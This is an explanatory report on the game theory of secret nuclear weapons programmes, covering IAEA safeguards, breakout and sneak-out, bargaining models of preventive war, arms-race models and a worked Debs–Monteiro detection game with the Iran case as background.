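# Secret nuclear weapons programmes: the game theory of cheating, detection and deterrence

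## Nuclear programmes and the game theory needed to study them

A secret nuclear weapons programme is a state's attempt to build a nuclear bomb without other states finding out in time to stop it. Before a state can make its first bomb, it must produce enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes several years. During that time, an enemy that learns of the programme can bomb the plants, impose sanctions or invade. Few governments would do the same to a state that already has the weapon, so a state that wants the bomb has a reason to hide the work and present the finished bomb as a fait accompli. Other states know this, and may have to decide whether to attack before they know what, if anything, the state is hiding. Game theory suits this problem because it is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

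Two players appear in nearly every model. The suspect state may or may not be building nuclear weapons. The deterrer is the state that tries to stop it from getting them, through threats, force or bargaining.

Iran in late 2026 shows how little a deterrer may know. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war, in which nuclear facilities were attacked again, began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, have not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. The agency is especially concerned about another uranium-enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors enter, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,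 its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, because a government that simply resents the inspectors, or fears that their reports will guide the next air raid, might behave in much the same way.

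### Bomb material, the treaty and the inspectors

One of the two routes to the material for a bomb is enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants, which today usually use fast-spinning centrifuges, raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The same machines can do both, and most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is already done by the time uranium reaches 60 per cent. That is why diplomats worry about the stock of highly enriched uranium Iran had before the 2025 strikes. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK Government, 2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, puts the amount that inspectors can no longer verify at 440 kg.

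Plutonium, the alternative, forms in uranium fuel while a reactor burns it, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade by 1966. The book chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* opens with a 1977 warning by a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, that an attack on the country would lead it to arm with nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia had no bomb, but its government could still try to benefit from being able to make one.

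Nearly all states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, and Article IV confirms every member's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A state can therefore come a long way towards a bomb under inspection, for declared civilian reasons, and then withdraw.

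The IAEA checks these promises through safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the basic agreement, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Overview*, inspectors compare a state's records with its actual stocks and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in places that hold declared material. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors information on the whole fuel cycle and access to more places, usually at a day's notice. Both agreements must be in force, and the agency must complete a long evaluation, before it will conclude that it sees no sign of undeclared material or activity anywhere in a country. It had done so for 75 states by June 2026, with 63 more under evaluation, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic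 Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026). The agency's board can find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran in June 2025, but the agency cannot force that state to comply.

These arrangements leave a would-be cheater two options. Breakout is an open dash for a bomb, using known facilities and material. Inspectors will probably notice quickly, so success depends on the breakout time, which is how long the state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decides to. The dash can work if that is shorter than the time other governments need to agree on a response and carry it out. In a sneak-out, the state builds the bomb at undeclared facilities, where it can work slowly as long as nobody finds them. Real cases can mix the two. Iran made its 440 kg in declared plants, under inspection, and inspectors lost sight of the uranium only afterwards.

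### The tools

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the player weighs each possibility by its probability, so a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 0.8 has a payoff of 0.2. (This supposes a player who neither likes nor dislikes risk, as the simple models do.)

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It can be worse for every player than some other outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Suppose each gets 3 for ambushing the other, 2 for peace, 1 for a gunfight and 0 for being ambushed. Each does better by shooting, whether the other holds fire (3 against 2) or shoots (1 against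 0). In equilibrium, both shoot and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if neither shot. Simple models of arms races often have the same structure.

Threats must also be credible, meaning that the player would still want to carry them out when the moment came. Suppose a state warns its upstream neighbour that it will end all trade if the neighbour builds a dam. The dam would lower the threatening state's payoff by 2, and ending trade would lower it by another 3. Once the dam is built, an embargo leaves the state at −5 and doing nothing leaves it at −2, so it does nothing. The neighbour can work this out beforehand, so it builds the dam. Game theorists solve such problems by reasoning backwards from the last move. A credible threat must also come with an assurance, a believable promise that a state which complies will not suffer anyway. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* quotes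 the economist Thomas Schelling's version: "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't."

Some games have no equilibrium in which the players act predictably. Game Theory 101's *Covert Nuclear Programs*, a short course page, uses penalty kicks to introduce the guessing game between a state that may be hiding a programme and one that may attack it. Suppose a goalkeeper who guesses correctly always saves, and that when the keeper guesses wrong, the kicker always scores on the right but only half the time on the left. The kicker's best plan is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, of shooting right one time in three and left two times in three. The keeper then concedes a third of the shots whether diving left or right. The kicker uses the weaker side more often because, if the kicker favoured the strong side, the keeper would always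 dive that way. In such a game, each player's probabilities are the ones that make the *opponent* indifferent between their options, which explains several surprising results about inspections.

Bayes' rule is the right way to revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose 10 out of 100 states have hidden programmes, and that 80 per cent of the states with a programme make a suspicious equipment purchase, as do 20 per cent of those without. The deterrer will then see 26 such purchases, 8 by states with a programme and 18 by states without. The probability that a state making the purchase has a programme is therefore 8/26, or about 31 per cent. This is about three times the original 10 per cent, but the state is still probably innocent.

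The last tool is discounting, which reflects that players care less about later benefits than about present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit one round from now counts for 0.9 of its value, and one two rounds from now for 0.81. A benefit of 1 in every round forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Dividing everything by 10 keeps the numbers small. The whole stream is then worth 1, with 0.1 coming from the present round and 0.9 from all later rounds.

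### Dividing a pie under the threat of war

Most models of preventive war build on the bargaining model in Fearon's article. Two states dispute something of value, such as territory or influence, and can either agree on a division or fight. Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. For example, suppose two players must split $100, and either can instead start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so neither will accept less than that. Both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 to fighting. This range is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of the war.

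A state can demand at least as much in peace as it would get in a war, so a weapon that improves its prospects in war can get it a better deal in negotiations without being used.

Fearon finds two explanations convincing for why states fight even though a better deal always exists. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and good reasons to bluff about it. If both players in the example feel sure of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. This can cause war even when nobody is mistaken about anything. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to use its new strength to ask for more, but no court can enforce that promise, and its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.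 On this account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his model, two sides divide a new pie in every round, and either can use force at any time to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys some of the pie. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than war would destroy. Powell also doubts that uncertainty explains as much about war as other scholars had thought. Britain, for example, went to war in 1939 as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted. Similarly, good intelligence about a nuclear programme may reassure a deterrer or convince it that it is time to strike.

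### The running example

The following numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. If the suspect state does not have the bomb, a war would give it 0.2 of the pie and the deterrer 0.6. This would be the case, for example, if war destroyed a fifth of the pie and the suspect state had one chance in four of winning the rest (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). The cost of preventive war, C, is the share of the pie that the war destroys, which is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2.

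With the bomb, the suspect state's war payoff rises to 0.6. This figure represents the stronger position of a state that others hesitate to attack. It is crude, because nobody expects a nuclear war to go well.

Suppose also, as Powell does, that the deterrer makes the offers and concedes no more than it must. An unarmed suspect state then gets 0.2 in peace and an armed one gets 0.6. If the bomb takes one round to build, the improvement starts in the next round, so the gain from the bomb, G, is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36. The programme's cost, k, is 0.1.

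| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| G | gain from the bomb: the discounted increase in what the suspect state can extract once armed | 0.36 |
| C | cost of preventive war: the total value it destroys, for both sides | 0.2 |
| k | cost of the programme: what the suspect state pays to build | 0.1 |
| p | detection probability: the chance that the deterrer discovers a programme while it can still stop it | varies |

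Suppose the deterrer sees a programme under way. Peace with an unarmed neighbour was worth 0.8 to it. If it lets the neighbour build the bomb, it loses G and is left with 0.44, whereas war now gives it 0.6. It therefore attacks, as it will in this set-up whenever G is greater than C.

The suspect state cannot offer the deterrer enough to prevent war. The most it can credibly offer is the whole pie in the present round, worth 0.1, and 0.4 of the pie in every later round, worth 0.36. The total is 0.46, less than the 0.6 the deterrer would get from war. A permanent split of 0.3 for the suspect state and 0.7 for the deterrer would leave both better off than war, but once armed the suspect state could get 0.6 by fighting and would have no reason to accept 0.3. If the bomb raised the suspect state's war payoff only to 0.3, G would be 0.09 and the deterrer would tolerate the bomb.

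Economic growth can shift power without anyone choosing to start an arms race, but a bomb programme is a decision, and the suspect state can foresee the response. If it builds in plain view, the deterrer attacks and the suspect state gets 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, compared with 0.2 if it never builds. So it does not build, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro (2014) prove this result in *Known Unknowns* for military investments that the other side can observe perfectly. The result no longer holds when p falls below 1. The suspect state may then gamble on a fait accompli, and the deterrer, aware of the temptation, may attack without conclusive evidence. This can lead to a mistaken war, meaning a preventive war against a state that was not building the bomb.

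## Working out why a state would want the bomb

In the running example, the suspect state wants the bomb for the concessions it could extract afterwards, and the prospect of war is enough to stop it. Another state might want the bomb only because it expects a rival to build one. Threatening that state can backfire by making it feel less safe. A government therefore needs some idea of which kind of state it faces before it makes threats. Asking won't settle the question, because both kinds will either deny having a programme or call it defensive.

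### Greed and fear as two different games

Suppose two rivals each decide once whether to arm, without seeing the other's choice. Being armed against an unarmed rival is worth 1, and being unarmed against an armed rival is worth -10. Arming also has a private cost, which covers money, lost trade and anything else the leader dislikes about it. The table gives one state's payoffs when that cost is 0.5 and when it is 4.

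| What happens | Payoff if arming costs 0.5 | Payoff if arming costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival does not | 0.5 | −3 |
| Neither arms | 0 | 0 |
| Both arm | −0.5 | −4 |
| Its rival arms and it does not | −10 | −10 |

At a cost of 0.5, arming is better whatever the rival does. If both states face this cost, both arm and get −0.5, although each could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the gunslingers' ambush. At a cost of 4, the state wants to arm only if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each may run off after a hare if he doubts the others. It has two equilibria, one with both states armed and one with neither armed, and both states prefer the second.

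Suppose an outside power threatens sanctions that would add 1 to the cost of arming. For a state with a cost of 0.5 that is sure its rival will stay unarmed, the payoff from arming falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so it decides not to arm. A state with a cost of 4 that sees a 20 per cent chance of its rival arming would not have armed even without the sanctions, because its expected loss was 2 if it stayed unarmed and 3.2 if it armed. But it may conclude from the threat that the outside power has sided with its rival. If it now puts the chance of its rival arming at 50 per cent, its expected loss is 5 if it stays unarmed and 4.5 if it arms, even with the sanctions, so the threat leads it to start a programme.

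### How fear of a few spreads to everyone

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described arms races as stag hunts. He thought races happened partly because leaders did not understand the game. The economists Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that leaders who understand the game perfectly can still end up in a race.

In their model, each state knows its own cost of arming but knows only how its rival's cost is distributed. With the payoffs above, suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and let q be the probability that the rival arms. A state that arms gets the advantage of 1 only if its rival stays unarmed, so its payoff is (1 − q) minus its cost. A state that stays unarmed gets −10q. It therefore arms if its cost is below 1 + 9q.

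States with costs below 1 arm even if q is zero. They make up 10 per cent of all states, so every state knows that q is at least 0.1, and states with costs below 1.9 arm too. That brings the share to 19 per cent and the cutoff to 2.71. Each further step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 10. After 22 steps the cutoff has passed 9, and it settles only at 10, where every state arms. Leaders can reason through all these steps before anyone has built anything. In 81 per cent of pairings, neither state would have armed if it had been sure that the other would not.

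The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only unarmed state. If that loss is 5, a state arms when its cost of arming is below 1 + 4q. The cutoff then rises from 1 to 1.4, then 1.56, and levels off at 1.67, so about 17 per cent of states arm. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for the cutoff when arming costs are evenly spread. If the advantage is worth a, the loss from being the only unarmed state is d, and the highest possible cost of arming is m, the cutoff is am/(m − d + a). If d is greater than m, the formula no longer applies and every state arms.

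Whether arming spreads depends less on how many states would arm regardless than on how costs are distributed. Suppose the loss from being unarmed is again 10 but the advantage is only 0.1, so that just 1 per cent of states are committed to arming. With evenly spread costs, everyone still arms. Now suppose the advantage is 1 again but low costs are rarer, so that the share of states with costs below x is (x/10)². Again 1 per cent are committed to arming, but the cutoff can settle at 1.11, and then only 1.2 per cent arm. Mutual arming is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Fear spreads through the whole population only if, at every cost level, there are enough slightly more aggressive states to frighten the next one. The exact requirement, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition, is that for every x, the share of states with costs below x, times d, is at least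 x.

The fear also has to be mutual. If everyone knew one state's cost of arming, and it was above 1.9, that state could stay unarmed and accept the 10 per cent risk of meeting a committed rival. The other 90 per cent of possible rivals, knowing this, could stay unarmed as well. So knowledge of one state's cost can be enough to stop fear from driving both to arm. But that cost includes what a leader privately thinks of nuclear weapons, which is hard to show to others.

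### What talk can repair

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Baliga and Sjöström treat an arms control treaty without an enforcer as cheap talk. It is not obvious that such talk can help, because every state, even the most aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed. Every state therefore has reason to send the most reassuring message, and if all of them do, nobody learns anything.

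Baliga and Sjöström showed that states can avoid this if each says "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding whether to arm. With the payoffs of the main example, the states divide as follows.

| Type | Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 1.38 | 14% | Dove | always arms |
| Fairly tough | 1.38 to 5 | 36% | Hawk | arms unless its rival also said Hawk |
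| Peaceable | above 5 | 50% | Dove | arms only if its rival said Hawk |

A very tough state says Dove because it wants to arm alone against a trusting rival. A peaceable state says Dove and means it, accepting a 14 per cent chance that its rival is lying. A fairly tough state cares most about not misjudging its rival's choice, so it says Hawk, which lets it know what the rival will do. Two hawks know that neither is tough enough to arm whatever the other does, so both can hold back. A hawk who meets a dove knows that both will arm. Without talk, an arms race is certain. With talk, neither state arms in 38 per cent of pairings, one arms alone in 14 per cent, and both arm in 48 per cent.

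Talk prevents arming much more often when committed aggressors have little to gain. If the advantage is worth only 0.01 and the loss from being unarmed is 20, everyone arms without talk, but with it neither state arms in about 88 per cent of pairings. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure approaches 100 per cent as the advantage shrinks towards zero, so long as the loss from being unarmed exceeds the highest possible cost of arming. These results require both sides to read the messages in the same way, and there is always another equilibrium in which nobody believes them and the arms race goes ahead.

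The historical examples illustrate the model's types but are weak evidence for the model. Britain, a sincere dove in the model's terms, proposed a pause in battleship building to Germany in 1912, and Germany turned it down. Hitler signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The model implies that someone judging a suspect state cannot use a peaceful declaration to tell the most harmless governments from the most dangerous, because both make one. A belligerent government may be easier to reach an agreement with than one that falsely claims to be peaceful.

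Leaders in this model choose only once, so they never have to worry about provoking anybody. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) lets them choose again in every period, so a state that arms risks starting a race with a rival that had no plans to arm. That risk can restrain even fairly aggressive states, and Balsgaard offers it as one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Perversely, adding states that would never arm makes cooperation in the repeated game harder to sustain, because an aggressor is less likely to face any response.

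### When either rival might get the bomb first

A state that fears a rival's bomb can attack instead of building its own. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that bargain over how to divide something of value while each has some chance, in every round, of acquiring a new weapon. They find that war can break out before either state has the weapon.

Suppose the two are evenly matched, and war would cost each of them 0.05 of the pie. A state that alone has the bomb would win a war nine times in ten. The discount factor is 0.9, as before. The stronger candidate has a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb each round and the laggard has 2 per cent. For the laggard, war now is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Whether it should wait depends on what its rival would do once armed:

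- If the laggard would still have only a 2 per cent chance per round of catching up, the armed rival would prefer a settlement to a war. Waiting is then worth at most 0.458 to the laggard, so it waits.
- If its chance of catching up would rise to 10 per cent, perhaps because it could then steal the design, the armed rival would attack to protect its monopoly. Waiting is worth at most 0.441, so the laggard attacks now.

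In both cases, the figure for waiting is based on the rival handing over the whole pie in the meantime, which is the most it could offer. The laggard in the second case goes to war because it expects a later war on worse terms, whereas Fearon's declining state fears only a worse peace settlement later. A better chance of catching up also makes the laggard less safe.

Bas and Coe see this logic in the Six-Day War of 1967, which began when neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though Israel was much closer to having one. Some historians think that Israel saw Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai as preparation for an attack on its nuclear site at Dimona, and struck first. Bas and Coe acknowledge that much of this history is disputed.

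Bas and Coe also consider why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The usual explanations are that war would have been too costly or that Americans would have thought it immoral. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence expected a Soviet test around 1953, so Washington may have thought it could put off the decision. They concede that the evidence fits the cost explanation just as well. Their model also leaves out the decision whether to pursue the bomb, which is this report's main subject, because it treats getting the weapon as a matter of luck.

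### Security, politics and prestige

In all of these models, the harm of being unarmed is taken as given. In practice, much of it depends on allies, and a firm alliance is one way to reduce a loss of 10 to a loss of 5. Alliances are central to *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro's (2016) account of every state known to have tried to get the bomb. In their account, a state is willing to build the bomb if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its enemies would rather live with its bomb than fight a preventive war. In the running example, the suspect state is willing, because G is greater than k, but has no opportunity, because G is also greater than C.

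A militarily weak state would gain more from a bomb than a strong one, but its enemies can attack it more easily. A strong state could get away with building a bomb but seldom needs one. A powerful ally can make the bomb unnecessary, but it can also protect a state while it builds one. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states have acquired nuclear weapons only when they faced a serious threat and either were strong compared with their enemies or had a powerful ally they did not fully trust. They also argue that the ally can stop a weak state's programme by threatening to abandon that state, as the United States did with Taiwan. A strong state could carry on alone, so the ally must offer it more protection or accept its bomb.

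The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that security explains so much. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sets out three models, of which security is only one. In the domestic politics model, nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces and politicians who would benefit from a programme push for one, and they use foreign threats mainly as arguments for it. In the norms model, leaders want or reject the bomb because of what it would show about the kind of country they run.

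India is Sagan's main example of domestic politics leading a state to the bomb. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war, but India did not explode a nuclear device until 1974. American intelligence had thought India could do so by 1967 or 1968, so India was evidently not rushing. It also did not consistently seek protection from a nuclear power. Its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, decided on the test with a few scientists and personal advisers, and reportedly told the defence minister only ten days beforehand. She was deeply unpopular at the time, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the test.

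South Africa's last white president, F. W. de Klerk, said the country built the bomb because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola in 1975. But South Africa had begun research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and the government approved construction of a device in 1974. The first device was too large for an aircraft to deliver. Sagan thinks the project began as a scheme to use nuclear explosions in mining and became military later.

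Sagan uses France as his example of a state that wanted the bomb for prestige. Its government started secret weapons research in December 1954, almost two years before the Suez crisis that supposedly convinced French leaders they could not rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy and several other countries faced much the same Soviet threat and did not build bombs. Sagan thinks a better explanation is that French leaders wanted France to be a great power again after the war and the loss of its empire.

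He warns analysts against observing that a state has armed and then working backwards to the threat that must have caused it. Debs and Monteiro's conclusions are somewhat exposed to this error, because they require that leaders *perceived* a serious threat, and few leaders with a bomb programme will deny that they did. However, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of several countries, concludes that security concerns lie behind many of the domestic and normative pressures. The disagreement is partly about degree. Without the Soviet army in Germany, French ambition might well not have led to a bomb, but West Germany faced the same army and did not build one.

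The models imply conflicting policies. If fear is the motive, the United States should promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If prestige is the motive, such promises do harm because they suggest that making nuclear threats is part of being a great power. If domestic politics is the motive, outsiders have limited influence, although they can strengthen a programme's opponents at home, for example by publicising its cost.

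Sagan's cases suggest asking whether the work began before or after the threat that supposedly explains it, whether the armed forces had a say in the design, and whether the government ever sought a security guarantee from a nuclear power. The answers usually become available only decades later, when archives open, so a government facing a live programme will have to guess at most of them.

### Which states hide

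Motive also affects how a state pursues the bomb. The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes four strategies in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). A sprinter builds as fast as it can without hiding the effort. A state in sheltered pursuit builds under the protection of a superpower that tolerates the programme, as Israel did in the 1960s with tacit American support. A hider builds in secret. A hedger keeps the means of building a bomb within reach without deciding to build one. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang puts Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran among the hedgers.

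Narang's later book uses a series of yes-or-no questions to work out which strategy a state will choose, as a review from NDU Press (2024) explains. States that feel reasonably safe, have a nuclear ally or cannot agree at home tend to hedge. If a threatened state has no nuclear ally and its politicians agree that they want the bomb, it will sprint unless somebody can stop it. If somebody can, it will look for a superpower to shelter it, and if it finds none, it must hide its programme or give it up.

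States that hide their nuclear programmes are therefore frightened and easy to attack, much like the weak states without allies that, by Debs and Monteiro's count, have never got the bomb. They hide partly because the deterrer can strike them.

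## Working out when a secret programme pays

A state that builds a bomb to win concessions has to hide it from the state trying to stop it, the deterrer, only until the bomb is finished. After that it wants the deterrer to know, because a secret weapon can't win concessions. Whether this fait accompli is worth attempting depends on how likely the deterrer is to find the programme in time, and on what the deterrer does if it looks and finds nothing. A deterrer that acts only on proof makes hiding attractive, while one that acts on suspicion will sometimes fight a mistaken war, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

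Debs and Monteiro work out both sides' choices together in *Known Unknowns*, with a game small enough to solve by hand.

### The order of moves

The game has two periods, with a pie of 1 to divide in each.

1. The suspect state decides in secret whether to build. Building costs k.
2. The deterrer hears what its intelligence services have found. If there is a programme, they find proof of it with probability p. If there is none, they find nothing.
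3. The deterrer either attacks or offers the suspect state a share of the first pie. The suspect state accepts the offer or fights.
4. In the second period the deterrer can see whether the suspect state has the bomb, and it makes another offer.

In this game, an attack in the first period always destroys the programme, so the suspect state is unarmed in the second. Any proof the intelligence services find is genuine, but if they find nothing, there may be no programme or they may have missed one.

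We work backwards from the second period, when an unarmed suspect state would get 0.2 from a war and an armed one 0.6. The deterrer offers exactly that much, and the suspect state accepts. In the first period the bomb is not ready, so 0.2 is again enough. G, C and k keep their starting values of 0.36, 0.2 and 0.1. The second pie is worth 0.9 times as much as the first, and a war destroys a fifth of the first pie but none of the second. The players get these totals over both periods.

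| What happens | Suspect state | Deterrer |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, no attack | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| No programme, attack | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| Programme, attack | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Programme, no attack | 0.64 | 1.16 |

With these payoffs, a state without a programme gets 0.38 whether or not the deterrer attacks it, because the deterrer never offers it more in peace than it would get from war. The deterrer therefore bears the whole cost of a war, and an attack hurts the suspect state only by destroying its programme. Real wars also harm the attacked state in other ways, so a real government with no programme would usually go to some trouble to avoid war.

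### Cases that end in peace

If the intelligence services never miss anything (p = 1), there is peace. The deterrer would attack any programme (1.32 against 1.16), so the suspect state does not build one.

Detection makes no difference if the bomb is worth too little. If the bomb raised the suspect state's war payoff only to 0.3, it would not be worth its cost of 0.1 even with no risk of discovery. If it raised the payoff to 0.4, G would be 0.18, which is more than the programme costs but less than the 0.2 the deterrer would lose by attacking. The suspect state would then build the bomb and the deterrer would leave it alone, even with proof of the programme, so there would be peace but one more nuclear-armed state.

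In the running example G exceeds both k and C, so the suspect state wants the bomb and the deterrer would fight to stop it. The outcome then depends on how well the deterrer can detect a programme. Suppose it attacks only when it has proof. A state that builds escapes notice with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is (1 − p)G, and building is not worthwhile if that is no more than k. Here (1 − p) × 0.36 falls to k = 0.1 when p reaches 0.72, and from there on the suspect state never builds. The deterrer can then safely treat finding nothing as a sign of innocence, even though at p = 0.75, for example, its services would miss one programme in four if the state did build.

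The full set of cases is as follows.

| Condition | Suspect state | Deterrer | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| G is at most k | never builds | has nothing to stop | never |
| G is above k but at most C | always builds | holds back, even with proof | never |
| G is above both, and (1 − p)G is at most k | never builds | would attack on proof | never |
| G is above both, and (1 − p)G is above k | sometimes builds | attacks on proof, and sometimes without it | sometimes |

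### When neither side can afford to be predictable

Now let p be 0.5. If the deterrer waits for proof, a programme has an average benefit of 0.18 and a cost of 0.1, so building is worthwhile. But if the suspect state were certain to build, the deterrer would attack whatever its intelligence services found, and building would be pointless. If the state were certain not to build, the deterrer would never attack without proof, and building would be worthwhile again. As with the penalty kick, the only equilibrium is a mixed strategy on each side, with each side's probabilities leaving the other indifferent between its options.

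The deterrer's intelligence services have found nothing, and it puts the chance of a hidden programme at b. If it attacks, it loses C, or 0.2, for certain. If it holds back, it loses G if there is a programme, which is bG on average. The losses are equal when b = C/G, or 56 per cent. The deterrer attacks if b is higher and holds back if b is lower.

The suspect state must therefore build just often enough to leave a deterrer that has found nothing 56 per cent sure that there is a programme. Call the building rate q. In a share q(1 − p) of all cases there is a programme that the services missed, and in a share 1 − q there is no programme. By Bayes' rule, b is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

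q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)] = C/G

Solving for q gives

q = 1 / [p + (1 − p)G/C]

With p = 0.5 and G/C = 1.8, that is 1/1.4, so the suspect state builds 71 per cent of the time.

The deterrer, for its part, must hold back just often enough to make a programme break even. Call that probability r. A builder gains G only if the services miss the programme and the deterrer then holds back, so (1 − p) × r × G must equal k. Hence

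r = k / [(1 − p)G]

Here r is 0.1/0.18, which happens to be 56 per cent as well. (The match with b is a coincidence of the starting values.)

It helps to imagine 630 identical disputes, a number that keeps the counts whole.

| | Attack on proof | Attack without proof | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 225 | 100 | 125 | 450 |
| No programme | 0 | 80 | 100 | 180 |

The deterrer goes to war in 405 of the 630 disputes, or 64 per cent. In 80 of those wars, about 20 per cent, it attacks a state that was not building a bomb, and each of these 80 wars begins after the intelligence services correctly reported that they had found no programme. In 125 disputes the suspect state gets its bomb.

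*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) offers two interpretations of a mixed strategy that are more sensible than a government choosing at random. A government may have definite reasons that outsiders cannot see, so its choice looks random to them. Or the probabilities may describe a population of states, each making a definite choice. In the second case, 71 per cent of states in the suspect state's position have a programme, and the deterrer does not know whether it faces one of them.

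The suspect state averages 0.38, the same as if it had never built, because 28 per cent of its programmes succeed, which is exactly the rate needed to cover their cost (k/G). It would gain from building in secret only if the deterrer trusted it not to build. The deterrer averages 1.32, the same as if it attacked every time and 0.2 less than it gets in peace. This loss, C, comes partly from the destruction of war and partly from the cost of programmes that mostly fail. It would disappear if the suspect state could convincingly show that it had not built.

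### Why better detection first means more programmes

In the model, the number of secret programmes rises as the deterrer's intelligence improves, until detection is good enough, and then drops to zero.

| Detection probability | Suspect state builds | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | Suspect state gets the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 72% | 44% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 68% | 32% | 18% |
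| 0.5 | 71% | 64% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 60% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | none | 0% |

Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the suspect state still builds 71 per cent of the time. The intelligence services now miss fewer programmes, so when they find nothing, the deterrer is only 43 per cent sure that there is a programme. That is below its threshold of 56 per cent, so it would always hold back. But then a programme would bring in 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, slightly more than it costs, and the suspect state would always build. The balance returns only when the building rate has risen to 81 per cent, because finding nothing then leaves the deterrer 56 per cent sure again.

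This balance holds only while the chance of detection is below 0.72. Above that, programmes would be caught too often to break even, even if the deterrer always held back without proof, so the suspect state never builds. Just below the threshold, it builds 82 per cent of the time and war follows 59 per cent of the time.

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better detection lowers both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. But below the threshold, the deterrer's average payoff is 1.32 at every detection rate, because its losses to finished bombs cancel its gain from fewer wars. Raising the detection rate p from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves it no better off, while raising p from 0.7 to 0.75 is worth 0.2. A government that judged its intelligence budget by the number of programmes would also wrongly conclude that the money had been making matters worse.

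The sudden drop is partly an artefact, since no real government knows p to two decimal places. The drop also requires the deterrer to know exactly what a programme costs the suspect state. If that cost varied from state to state and the deterrer could not observe it, the building rate would still climb at first, but would then decline gradually as the states with the most expensive programmes dropped out one after another.

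### Costlier programmes and cheaper wars

It matters for policy that the suspect state's own cost, k, appears only in the formula for the deterrer's behaviour, and the cost of war, C, appears only in the formula for the suspect state's behaviour.

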